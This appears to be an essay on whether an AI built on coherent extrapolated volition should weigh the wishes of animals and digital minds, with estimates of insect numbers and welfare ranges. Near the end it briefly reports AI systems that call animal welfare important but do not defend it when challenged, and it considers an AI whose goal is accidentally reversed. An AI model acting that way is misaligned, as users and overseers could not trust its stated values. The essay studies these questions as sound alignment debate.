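Any procedure that heeds objections more readily than proposals favors leaving the forest alone, since the other three options all require the AI to change something. But whether someone is objecting or proposing depends on what is treated as the default. A woman who wants the AI to rid the deer of worms is proposing a change to the forest, but she is also objecting to the deer's pain, which the AI would knowingly allow to continue when it could easily stop it. If the AI treats the present state of nature as the default, it gives people who want nature left alone an advantage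 they have not earned by caring more or having better reasons.

The AI might therefore find coherent support for keeping the forest, not replacing its animals with machines, and relieving the worst suffering where this changes little else. That would include curing a painful disease but not abolishing wolves. This is a guess about billions of people, based on one Irish assembly, a few surveys and some philosophical cases.

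People might also divide the world among themselves. Some may want to live near untouched forests, and others near forests where no fawn starves. The AI could leave this to individual taste, as CEV does with pizza toppings. Unlike a topping, however, a fawn can feel. A fawn that starves in an untouched forest gains nothing from the AI's care for fawns in the next valley, so people who care about her would still object wherever the forest was.

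## What would happen if every sentient being were included?

If the AI extrapolated only human wishes, it would feed a starving fawn only if enough humans, on reflection, wanted it to. Moret's proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), would give the fawn's own wishes direct influence. Its goal is to do what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree that they want if they could think for much longer and under better conditions. The extrapolation base would grow from about 8 billion humans to include every animal that can feel and any *digital minds*, computer programs that can feel.

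### How a fawn would get a say

SCEV has five steps, which the AI would keep repeating.

1. *Admit the members.* The AI admits every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. The fawn gets in easily, and bees probably do too.
2. *Weigh their interests.* The AI gives less weight to a being that may not be sentient, or whose feelings would be faint.
3. *Model their minds.* The AI builds a model of each member's mind and extrapolates it, as CEV does with humans.
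4. *Find what they agree on.* The AI acts on the preferences that the improved models share.
5. *Update the membership.* After each action, the AI checks which sentient beings now exist, adds the new ones and decides again.

Moret cut the details of the weighting from his published paper but explained them online when a reader asked whether an ant would count as much as a person. The AI would multiply the probability that a being is sentient by how strong its interest would be if it were sentient. Suppose a dust mite has a 1% chance of being sentient and, if it is, drying out is a thousandth as bad for it as dying of thirst is for a person. Its interest in water would then count 1/100,000 as much as the person's. Moret doesn't reduce the mite's weight further because of its species. If scientists proved that mites are sentient, its weight would rise a hundredfold.

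Modeling the members could also create new ones. As with the hen, a detailed enough model of the fawn might itself have feelings, and under SCEV the AI would then have to include it and model it too. The second model might also have feelings, and so on. The AI could avoid this by keeping its models too crude to feel anything, but then it might get the fawn's wishes wrong.

### Why newcomers have to wait

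SCEV takes account of future beings only once they exist. Moret thinks it would be disastrous for the AI to serve everyone it expects to exist after its next action, though that might seem fairer. Suppose the base has 100 members, who want many different and difficult things, and the AI can easily create a million digital minds that want only to see a green light. If its goal were to satisfy as many as possible of the beings that exist afterwards, it could create the million minds and switch on the light. This would satisfy more than 99.9% of them, but the original 100 might get nothing.

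Under Moret's rule, the AI consults only the 100 existing members. They would refuse to let it create the million new minds, because they know that any minds it creates will join the base and influence everything it does afterward. Since existing members decide who joins, the AI cannot make its job easier by choosing whom it has to please.

This works against an AI that tries to choose its own members, but the membership can also change without the AI's involvement. A housefly lays hundreds of eggs, and each one that hatches adds to the influence of flies. A reader of the paper also pointed out that minds with enormous desires might arrive from another star or come from a laboratory the AI does not control. Nobody in the base would have agreed to create them, but once they existed, the AI would have to serve them too.

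The AI might even accidentally create more beings whose preferences it had to include. Moret suggests that a superintelligence could contain *sentient subroutines*, parts of its own program that feel because feeling helps them do their work. An AI that ran a trillion copies of one would have to include them all, so a programming decision about efficiency could change the AI's goals.

### Would the victims protect themselves?

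Moret's main argument for SCEV concerns *s-risks* (risks of astronomical suffering), events that would cause far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. For example, people who love nature might have the AI fill lifeless planets with plants and animals. If most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy their lives, this would vastly increase suffering. The same could happen by accident if microbes on a badly cleaned spaceship reached another planet and evolved into animals that feel.

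Moret gives several reasons why animals and digital minds would be more likely victims than humans left out of the base. Copying a digital mind might take very few resources. A population of wild animals can go on suffering for millions of years without anyone sustaining it, whereas humans would try to take control, improve their lives or stop having children. It is also harder to tell whether an insect or a program is suffering than whether a person is, since a person can say so.

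If the base included only humans, the only wishes against such a disaster would come from people who cared about the victims. Under SCEV, the victims' own wishes would count as soon as the victims existed. Moret thinks that the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, and an astronomical number of beings would have it in such a disaster. He concludes that it would become almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow suffering on this scale.

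The argument depends on there being some chance that humans, on reflection, would cause or tolerate such suffering. Moret quotes Sotala and Gloor's claim that nearly all plausible value systems would favor avoiding it. He uses the claim to show how bad the suffering would be, but it also gives some reason to expect extrapolated humans to prevent the suffering even if the victims were not included. This reason is not conclusive, because people can want to avoid something and still want something else more.

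A bigger problem is that SCEV is much better at stopping suffering that has already begun than at preventing it. If the AI sent mice and owls to a planet 20 light-years away but stayed on Earth, news that the mice were starving would take 20 years to reach it and its response would take another 20, by which time those mice would be long dead. To respond in time, the AI would have to send a copy of itself with them. If it sent only microbes, animals that could feel might not evolve for hundreds of millions of years, and until then they would have no influence on whether the AI cleaned the planet. Present members of SCEV could still think ahead on the victims' behalf, but the humans in an ordinary CEV could do the same.

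The victims' wishes also need enough weight to exceed the opposing ones. Suppose 8 billion people each have a wish of strength 1 to watch simulated wars, and the simulations contain 100 billion digital soldiers. If the soldiers can feel, each has a wish of strength 100 for the wars to stop. An AI that gives them a 1% chance of being sentient counts their wishes as 100 billion × 0.01 × 100, or 100 billion. That is more than the viewers' 8 billion, so it stops the wars. If it gives them a 0.05% chance, their wishes come to only 5 billion, and the wars continue. Moret's third reason for expecting strange minds to be victims is that nobody can tell whether they suffer, but this uncertainty is also a reason for the AI to give them little weight.

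The danger is therefore greatest for beings whose sentience is most in doubt, and SCEV can protect them only by giving them substantial weight, even though they may feel nothing. That weight would also give them influence over every other decision, and some of these beings are extremely numerous.

### How many insects are there?

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combines about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites. It estimates that the world's soil contains about 10 billion billion (10<sup>19</sup>) arthropods, which are animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton, such as insects, spiders and woodlice. The true number could be half or double that.

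More than 95% of these animals are mites, which are related to spiders, or springtails, which are tiny relatives of insects. That leaves at most about 500 million billion (5 × 10<sup>17</sup>) insects in the soil, and arthropods that live above ground add little to the total. The estimate is rough because researchers have taken few samples in deserts and know little about the number of flying insects.

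Suppose the AI gives each of these animals a 10% chance of being sentient, and thinks that its interests, if it is, are a thousandth as strong as a human's. Each one then counts for a ten-thousandth of a person. This is how they would compare with 8 billion humans:

| Group | Estimated number | Combined weight, if all humans together weigh 1 | Weight per animal at which the group would equal humanity |
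|---|---|---|---|
| Ants, except those in trees | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 625 | 1.6 in 10 million |
| Soil insects, at most | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6,250 | 1.6 in 100 million |
| All soil arthropods | 10<sup>19</sup> | 125,000 | 8 in 10 billion |

With a 10% chance of sentience, the arthropods would together outweigh humanity unless the AI treated each one's interests as less than a 125-millionth as strong as a person's. Nobody knows enough about mites to rule out interests that weak, but there is no evidence for such a precise figure. Designers who chose it would probably do so to keep humans in charge.

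Moret's rule for admitting members makes the result even less stable, because somebody has to decide what chance of sentience is negligible. If the AI thinks mites have a 1% chance of being sentient, they have no influence with a cutoff of 2% but could outweigh everyone else with a cutoff of 0.5%.

### How much is a silkworm worth?

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, has tried to replace such guesses with estimates of each animal's *welfare range*, the difference between the best and the worst that the animal can feel, as a fraction of the human range. Since nobody can measure feelings directly, its researchers searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal feels, such as the ability to unlearn a response that no longer brings a reward. They then combined the results in several models.

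The middle estimate is 0.332 for chickens and 0.515 for pigs. The last column below applies the figures for three kinds of farmed insects to all 500 million billion soil insects, most of which may be quite unlike the farmed ones.

| Insect | Middle estimate | Range from 5th to 95th percentile | Weight of all soil insects, if all humans together weigh 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | 4.4 million |
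| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 810,000 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 | 125,000 |

These estimates already allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing, so they don't need to be reduced again for doubt. The median estimates may be too low for Moret's purposes, because multiplying strength by probability gives an average over everything that might be true, and a small chance that silkworms feel a great deal raises the average much more than the median. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, whose estimates also take account of how many nerve cells each animal has, gives silkworms a median of 0.001 but an average of 0.018. At 0.018 each, soil insects would outweigh humans by more than a million to one.

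Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders. They imply that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, which Rethink Priorities, too, finds implausible. In *New Open Access Book*, Bob Fischer, who led the effort to turn the work into a book, adds that a welfare range gives an animal's moral weight only under controversial assumptions. One of these is hedonism, the view that only feelings make a life go well or badly. But Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism would lower the estimates by about two-thirds at most. If each insect had a third of the silkworm's estimated weight, the insects would still outweigh humans by about 40,000 to one.

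Some philosophers also question whether smaller minds have smaller welfare ranges. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of a book by Tatjana Višak, Faria (2024) explains that comparing welfare across species first requires settling whether they have equal capacities for it. If all sentient animals had equal capacities, a 10% chance of sentience would give each insect a tenth of a person's moral weight, and soil insects would together outweigh humans by about 6 million to one.

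The problem is much older than SCEV. The title of Sebo (2023), *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, is a pun on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" and refers to the idea that enough insects with tiny amounts of happiness could matter more than a smaller number of very happy humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, argue that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization". They note that some people would find this absurd enough to reject the principles instead.

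SCEV does not imply that an AI should let humans die out and breed ants instead. A reader of Moret's paper drew that conclusion after calculating that the resources that support one human could support about 10 million ants. It would follow if the AI had to produce as much satisfaction as possible, but SCEV serves the wishes of beings that already exist, and an ant gains nothing from the existence of 10 million others. Humans would be in danger only if the existing ants, after extrapolation, wanted something that humans prevented them from getting.

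### Can an AI add up wishes?

These sums model SCEV as an election in which every insect votes on every question, whereas CEV acts on coherence rather than totals, and strong opposition can stop the AI from acting on a preference. An ant has no view on how courts should work, so 50 million billion ants contribute nothing to that question, whatever weight they have. Making ants clever enough to have a view would raise the same problem as the brilliant hen.

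Insects might still agree on a few things, such as not being crushed, and humans can hardly do anything without crushing insects. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, a square meter of topsoil contains tens of thousands of arthropods on average. If the number is 50,000, a family of four building a house on 100 square meters would disturb 5 million animals. If each animal counted as a ten-thousandth of a person, the animals would outweigh the family by 500 to 4.

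Moret hopes that a superintelligence could usually satisfy everyone, for example by moving the soil and its inhabitants before the family started to build. He thinks the AI would cause something like human extinction only if no physically possible outcome respected more of the volitions together, which he considers unlikely but worth worrying about. His hope is reasonable for one house but less reassuring for all the farms, roads and cities on Earth, because a plan that no member strongly opposes gets harder to find as the base grows. If strong opposition blocks the AI from acting, it will most likely do very little, rather than give ants control of the world.

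The AI would need a common scale to decide whose opposition is strong. The mink experiment compared how much the same animals wanted a pool and hay, but it could not show whether a mink wants to swim more than a man wants a fur coat. *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the book from Rethink Priorities' project, starts from the lack of an accepted method for comparing welfare between species. Comparing the strength of their wishes is at least as hard.

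The AI could give every member the same amount of influence, so that an ant's strongest wish counted as much as a person's. That would treat individuals equally, but give almost all the influence to the smallest animals. The AI could instead weigh wishes by felt intensity, but it would then depend on estimates such as those of silkworms' welfare ranges. These might indicate how bad it is for a silkworm to be boiled alive, but not how much she would care about anything she never feels.

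The reader who worried about ants looked for a workable scale and concluded that a being's preferences must count roughly in proportion to its body size. This would keep land arthropods from dominating through sheer numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that their total dry mass is about 300 million metric tons, similar to that of humans and their livestock combined. But the only reason to choose body size is that it gives an acceptable answer. It would also make a blue whale count for more than a thousand people, and a heavy adult for more than a small child.

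Each of these scales would give a different group control, and the AI could not ask the members to choose a scale without first deciding how to count their answers. The same problem exists among humans but matters much less, because most people's strongest wishes are probably similar enough in strength that counting each person equally is not badly wrong. Counting a person and a mite equally could misjudge the relative strength of their wishes by a factor of a billion.

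### Wolves, wasps and other strange voters

Yudkowsky feared what extrapolated animals might want, and predators seem the obvious example. A wolf wants to chase and eat deer. An AI that extrapolated that wish and gave it influence might help wolves hunt, or even create more animals for them to kill.

Moret accepts that nobody can completely rule out a bad result of this kind, but he thinks the probability is negligible because the prey would be in the base too. Each deer strongly wants not to be torn apart, and in any disaster large enough to count as an s-risk, the base would include an astronomical number of victims.

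This reply works only if the victims outnumber the animals that harm them, or care much more. Deer outnumber wolves, but parasites often outnumber their hosts. Some parasitic wasps lay dozens of eggs in one living caterpillar, and the larvae eat it from the inside. Suppose the caterpillar wants this to stop with a strength of 100, and each of 30 larvae wants to go on eating with a strength of 5. Together, the larvae outweigh the caterpillar by 150 to 100. The result would reverse if the caterpillar's wish were twice as strong, but nobody knows how strong either wish is, or whether any of these animals feel anything.

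Moret's reply also assumes that being eaten is worse than going hungry. But a wolf that catches nothing starves, which takes much longer than most kills, so the comparison is closer than it looks when one considers only the kill. The deer's suffering may still add up to more than the wolf's, because she needs many deer over her lifetime.

The conflict between predators and prey could often be resolved, because predators do not want their victims to suffer. A wolf wants meat and perhaps the excitement of a chase. A superintelligence could presumably give her both without a deer, just as it could give people the taste of chicken without a hen. Wasp larvae need food, which could come from something that feels nothing. The conflict would be much harder to resolve if an extrapolated wolf came to value the kill itself, as some human hunters do, and nobody knows whether she would.

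If the AI did meet everyone's needs in this way, little of wild nature would remain. The same reader objected that SCEV would turn the planet into a giant zoo, with meat substitutes for predators and birth control for insects. Moret answered that he saw nothing morally wrong with intervening in nature, and that he expected the animals' extrapolated volitions to favor some intervention of this kind. If he is right, people who want to keep a forest wild would not get their way. They might persuade enough other humans to leave it alone under a human-only CEV, but SCEV would also count the preferences of the animals living there, such as fawns that do not want to starve.

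Strange wishes could also be dangerous without being violent. In an online discussion of SCEV, someone imagined a vast alien civilization whose members slightly dislike the fact that humans exist. None of them would harm us, but there are so many of them that their combined dislike outweighs our wish to live. One reply was that any procedure that combines wishes has this problem, including ordinary CEV.

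In that example, the human victims lose even though their volitions are in the base. Moret's argument works for victims who are very numerous and whose wishes are very strong. It is much weaker for a rare animal, such as one of the last few rhinos, if billions of other creatures each stood to gain a little from its pain.

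## Are there workable designs between excluding animals and giving them a full vote?

Under a human-only CEV, hens may stay in cages because too few people care about them. If CEV includes every sentient being, mites might stop a family from building a house. Designers could instead let animals vote but give humans a veto, let animals block outcomes but not propose them, appoint people to speak for animals, guarantee animals a minimum of protection, or let humans admit animals later.

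### An animal vote that humans can reject

Yudkowsky would already let the project's contributors veto the CEV of a cruel majority, so he asks why the AI should not first run an "Animal-CEV", with other animals in the base alongside humans, and let the contributors veto the result if necessary. He again answers that animals have no cooperation to withhold. That may explain why designers need not offer animals a vote, but it doesn't show whether a vote subject to a veto would work.

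The veto starts with everyone's CEV, which the contributors then accept or reject in a yes-or-no vote. The AI weights each vote by how much that person contributed. If the contributors reject the result, the fallback leaves out the parts of humanity that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. The AI also deletes any worry people have about the vote, so that they can't shape their wishes to pass it.

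The AI could try an Animal-CEV first and go on to the human-only version if the contributors rejected the result. This would give animals a chance to vote while protecting humans if, for example, squirrels turned out to want absolute power. But the contributors could only accept or reject the result as a whole, so if including insects made it unacceptable, chimpanzees and hens would lose their votes too.

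The check could also let through a result that most people would hate. Yudkowsky has the contributors judge only whether this result is too horrible to allow, without considering whether a later stage might turn out better. If following the animals' wishes meant turning every forest into a zoo and closing half the world's roads, the contributors might approve it as bearable, even though they and nearly everyone else would prefer the human-only result.

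### Would a hen survive the fallback?

If the AI applied the fallback's test to animals as well, it would discard nearly all of a hen's will, because a hen with unchecked power would look after herself and perhaps her chicks. Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that selfish people could not complain about this does not apply to her, because she has no opinion on whether it is acceptable to disregard others. She disregards them because, as far as anyone knows, she cannot consider what is good for them.

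A six-month-old baby would fail for the same reason if the AI tested her as she is, but she would pass if it first extrapolated her into a decent adult. A hen might pass too, but only if the designers made her kind as well as brilliant.

If "others" includes animals, humans who are indifferent to them would also lose influence. The fallback discards portions of a person's will, so a man who cares about people but not hens might keep his say on schools and lose it on farms. Only people who care about animals would then decide about farms, so the hens would probably do well without any votes. But the indifferent may be a majority, and they can refuse to support a project that might discard their wishes.

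### A right to say no

If animals could only veto proposals, humans would decide what to propose. An animal could block whatever would harm her, but she could not impose her own goals, however strange, on anyone. The AI would need to predict only the aversions she already has, which it could do without modeling a far more intelligent version of her.

This is close to Cederborg's rule, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, that wishes about a person should count only if they show concern for that person or that person approves of them. If the rule covered hens, the AI would ignore a sadist's wish to hurt a hen but could still act on a vet's wish to vaccinate her, because the vet's wish shows concern for her.

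However, a farmer who cages hens usually wants cheap eggs, and the hens' suffering is a side effect. If his wish is not "about" the hens, the rule would not close factory farms. If it is about them because they are harmed, then a family's wish for a house is also about every mite in the soil underneath. Designers could restrict the right to severe harms and to animals that are very probably sentient, but they would then be deciding in advance which harms to forbid, and the animals' own objections would matter much less.

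A right to block also works badly when two animals need opposite things. A deer would block any plan in which a wolf eats her, and the wolf would block any plan in which it starves. The AI then has no permitted option unless it can find the wolf other food. The designers could limit the right to what the AI does, as opposed to what it allows, but then the wolf would go on eating deer, and a hen could object to a new cage but not ask to leave her old one.

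### People who speak for animals

Courts and parents already speak for babies, and trustees could do the same for animals. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens of the societies they live in, and that people who know them well should interpret what they want. Donaldson and Kymlicka would treat wild animals more like foreign nations, whose territory and independence humans should respect. In a CEV, the trustees would be included in the base as the animals' representatives, and the AI would extrapolate the trustees' judgment of what the animals want rather than what the trustees want for themselves.

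The main difficulty is that trustees may substitute their own values for the animals'. One trustee, who thinks all farming is wrong, might ask the AI to stop breeding hens. Another, who grew up on a farm, might ask for bigger sheds. Both could know hens well and sincerely claim to speak for them, but hens have no view on whether more of them should exist.

Trustees would have to settle many questions of this kind. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a post from the animal advocacy group Anima International, lists several on which even advocates disagree, such as how far to intervene in nature and how many hours of mild pain are as bad as a minute of extreme pain. The author's colleague Vasco Grilo estimates that a human's capacity for welfare is between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's. Two honest trustees could therefore ask for very different amounts of influence for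 the same chickens.

Designers could let trustees speak for animals only on questions where the animals' behavior might prove them wrong. A trustee who said that mink don't care about swimming would have to explain why mink push heavy doors to reach water. This rule would keep trustees honest about cages and pools, but it would bar them from speaking on whether wolves should exist. It also wouldn't satisfy someone like Bob, who doesn't care about hens and already thinks it unfair to give them votes, because he would see a trustee as an animal lover who gets a second vote.

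### A minimum fixed in advance

Designers could instead leave animals out of the extrapolation base and forbid the AI to treat them worse than some minimum standard, whatever humans turned out to want. The designers would set this standard in terms of animals' welfare, so nobody would have to extrapolate animals' preferences. Moret and three co-authors, including Peter Singer, propose something similar for present-day AI in *AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that we should prevent harm to animals when this requires no significant sacrifice, and that AI systems should therefore have at least a basic concern for animal welfare.

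Fixing minimum standards permanently brings back the problem that CEV was meant to solve. The ancient Greeks would have been sure of their minimum standards too, and an AI that kept to them forever would have kept their mistakes. Dickens similarly objects to writing values into today's AI systems because he thinks it locks those values in. The designers could let extrapolated humans repeal the minimum, but if repeal were easy, hens would be no safer than they were without it.

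One way to reduce the risk is to fix only what people are very sure of. The Anima International post gives 98% confidence that an AI should treat animals as sentient, 85% that it should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and 70% that it should work to abolish slaughter for food, clothing and research. The post suggests looking for the smallest set of values that would make the future reliably good for animals, perhaps just compassion and fairness towards every being that can suffer, and leaving harder questions to a wiser AI. But principles that broad may not protect hens, since the post also notes that many intelligent people who believe deeply in compassion and fairness give animals almost no moral weight. A ban on battery cages would protect hens better, and it is less risky than it sounds, because the post gives only a 10% chance that hens in such cages have lives worth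 living.

The phrase "significant cost" is another weak point. If the AI judges cost by what humans want, people who don't care about hens could call a small rise in the price of eggs significant.

A minimum must also survive later changes to the AI. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to give a small language model compassion for animals by training it on about 3,000 artificial documents. The documents resembled reports from respected institutions and described concern for welfare as part of doing a job well, without telling the model that it should care. The model then scored 77% on a test of 26 questions about how to treat animals, while a model trained on sample questions and compassionate answers scored 40%. But the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals.

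The comparison favored the documents because they contained about 27 times as much text on compassion as the sample answers. Another AI graded the test, and a model can write a compassionate answer without acting on it. A team led by the Anima International post's author found that most current AI systems call animal welfare important when asked, but differ widely in whether they defend it when it conflicts with something else or the user objects. These results don't show what a superintelligence would do, but they suggest that people don't yet know how to give an AI a minimum that stays fixed.

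### Letting humans admit animals later

The process could also start with humans alone, who could then admit other species by consensus. A reader proposed this in a discussion of *Moral Alignment*, a blog post in favor of aligning AI with all beings directly. The reader was thinking of beings with intelligence like ours, and suggested a rough test: whether they would fit into the Federation, the union of intelligent species in *Star Trek*. A species' wishes would have no direct influence until humans admitted it, and would then count like anyone else's.

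CEV already lets extrapolated humans add members, so this design mostly adds an explicit procedure for doing so. A determined minority could still block newcomers. Hens would almost certainly fail the *Star Trek* test, although they are among the animals that humans harm most.

Another participant thought the question could wait until people were wiser, since the universe will last a long time. The first reader replied that waiting might be too late, because whether anyone else was included would then depend on humanity's values alone. Delay could also harm animals alive now. If the AI could quickly work out what humans would decide, waiting would do little harm, but if people deliberated for decades, the hen would die in her cage unless they protected her in the meantime.

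### Three hard cases

The designs differ most clearly when applied to a factory farm, a wolf that hunts deer, and a huge population of insects.

| Design | Factory farm | Wolf and deer | Huge insect population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal vote with a human veto | Probably closes, if the contributors accept the whole result | Depends on how the AI weighs their wishes | May dominate the result and cause the contributors to reject it |
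| Right to block | Closes only if the right covers side effects and existing cages | Deadlock, unless the wolf has other food | Could stop most building |
| Trustees | Closes or improves, depending on the trustees | Their trustees make opposite demands | Trustees have little evidence to go on |
| Fixed minimum | Closes if the minimum forbids such cages | Nothing changes, unless the minimum covers harm the AI allows | Some protection, but no power |
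| Admission by consensus | Stays open unless humans want it closed | Neither has a say | Humans would almost certainly never admit them |

Only a fixed minimum of protection for animals could both guarantee that the farm closes and keep insects from taking control, because it protects animals without counting their votes. For the same reason, it does not resolve the conflict between the wolf and the deer.

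### How trying to include animals could backfire

Moret gives two reasons why trying to include every sentient being might leave them worse off. First, the designers might narrowly miss their target. An AI that valued digital minds might create, say, a trillion of them and overlook the suffering of one in a hundred, leaving ten billion suffering. An AI that cared nothing for digital minds might create only a billion for its own purposes, so fewer would suffer even if all of them did. Second, an accident could reverse the AI's goal, so that it did the opposite of what all sentient beings want.

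A human-only CEV could go wrong in the same ways, since humans might also want digital minds, and a version with its goals reversed would be terrible for humans. But the risk of a near miss, in which the AI gets the values slightly wrong, is a stronger objection to giving animals a full vote than to setting a minimum standard for their treatment. A rule against causing severe suffering gives the AI no reason to create anyone, so if it misjudged what hens feel, it would protect them too little but wouldn't create more of them.

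Moret's other reason is the risk of a backlash from decision-makers who want a human-only base. A participant in the *Moral Alignment* discussion described how an agreement might fail. If vegans insist on adding animals, Mormons might insist on adding God, and others might want to add trees, the dead or people not yet born. If each group refuses to join until its demand is met, nobody agrees on anything, and the most powerful do as they like.

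A minimum standard requires less of the other parties, because they keep all their votes and give up only some ways of treating animals. Moret and his co-authors seem to have reasoned similarly. In a 2026 reply to critics, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, they say they asked for only "basic" concern for animals in language models because of practical constraints, not because they think animals are owed nothing more. Someone who thinks hens deserve a vote could ask for the minimum first, although opponents who expect further demands may resist even the minimum.
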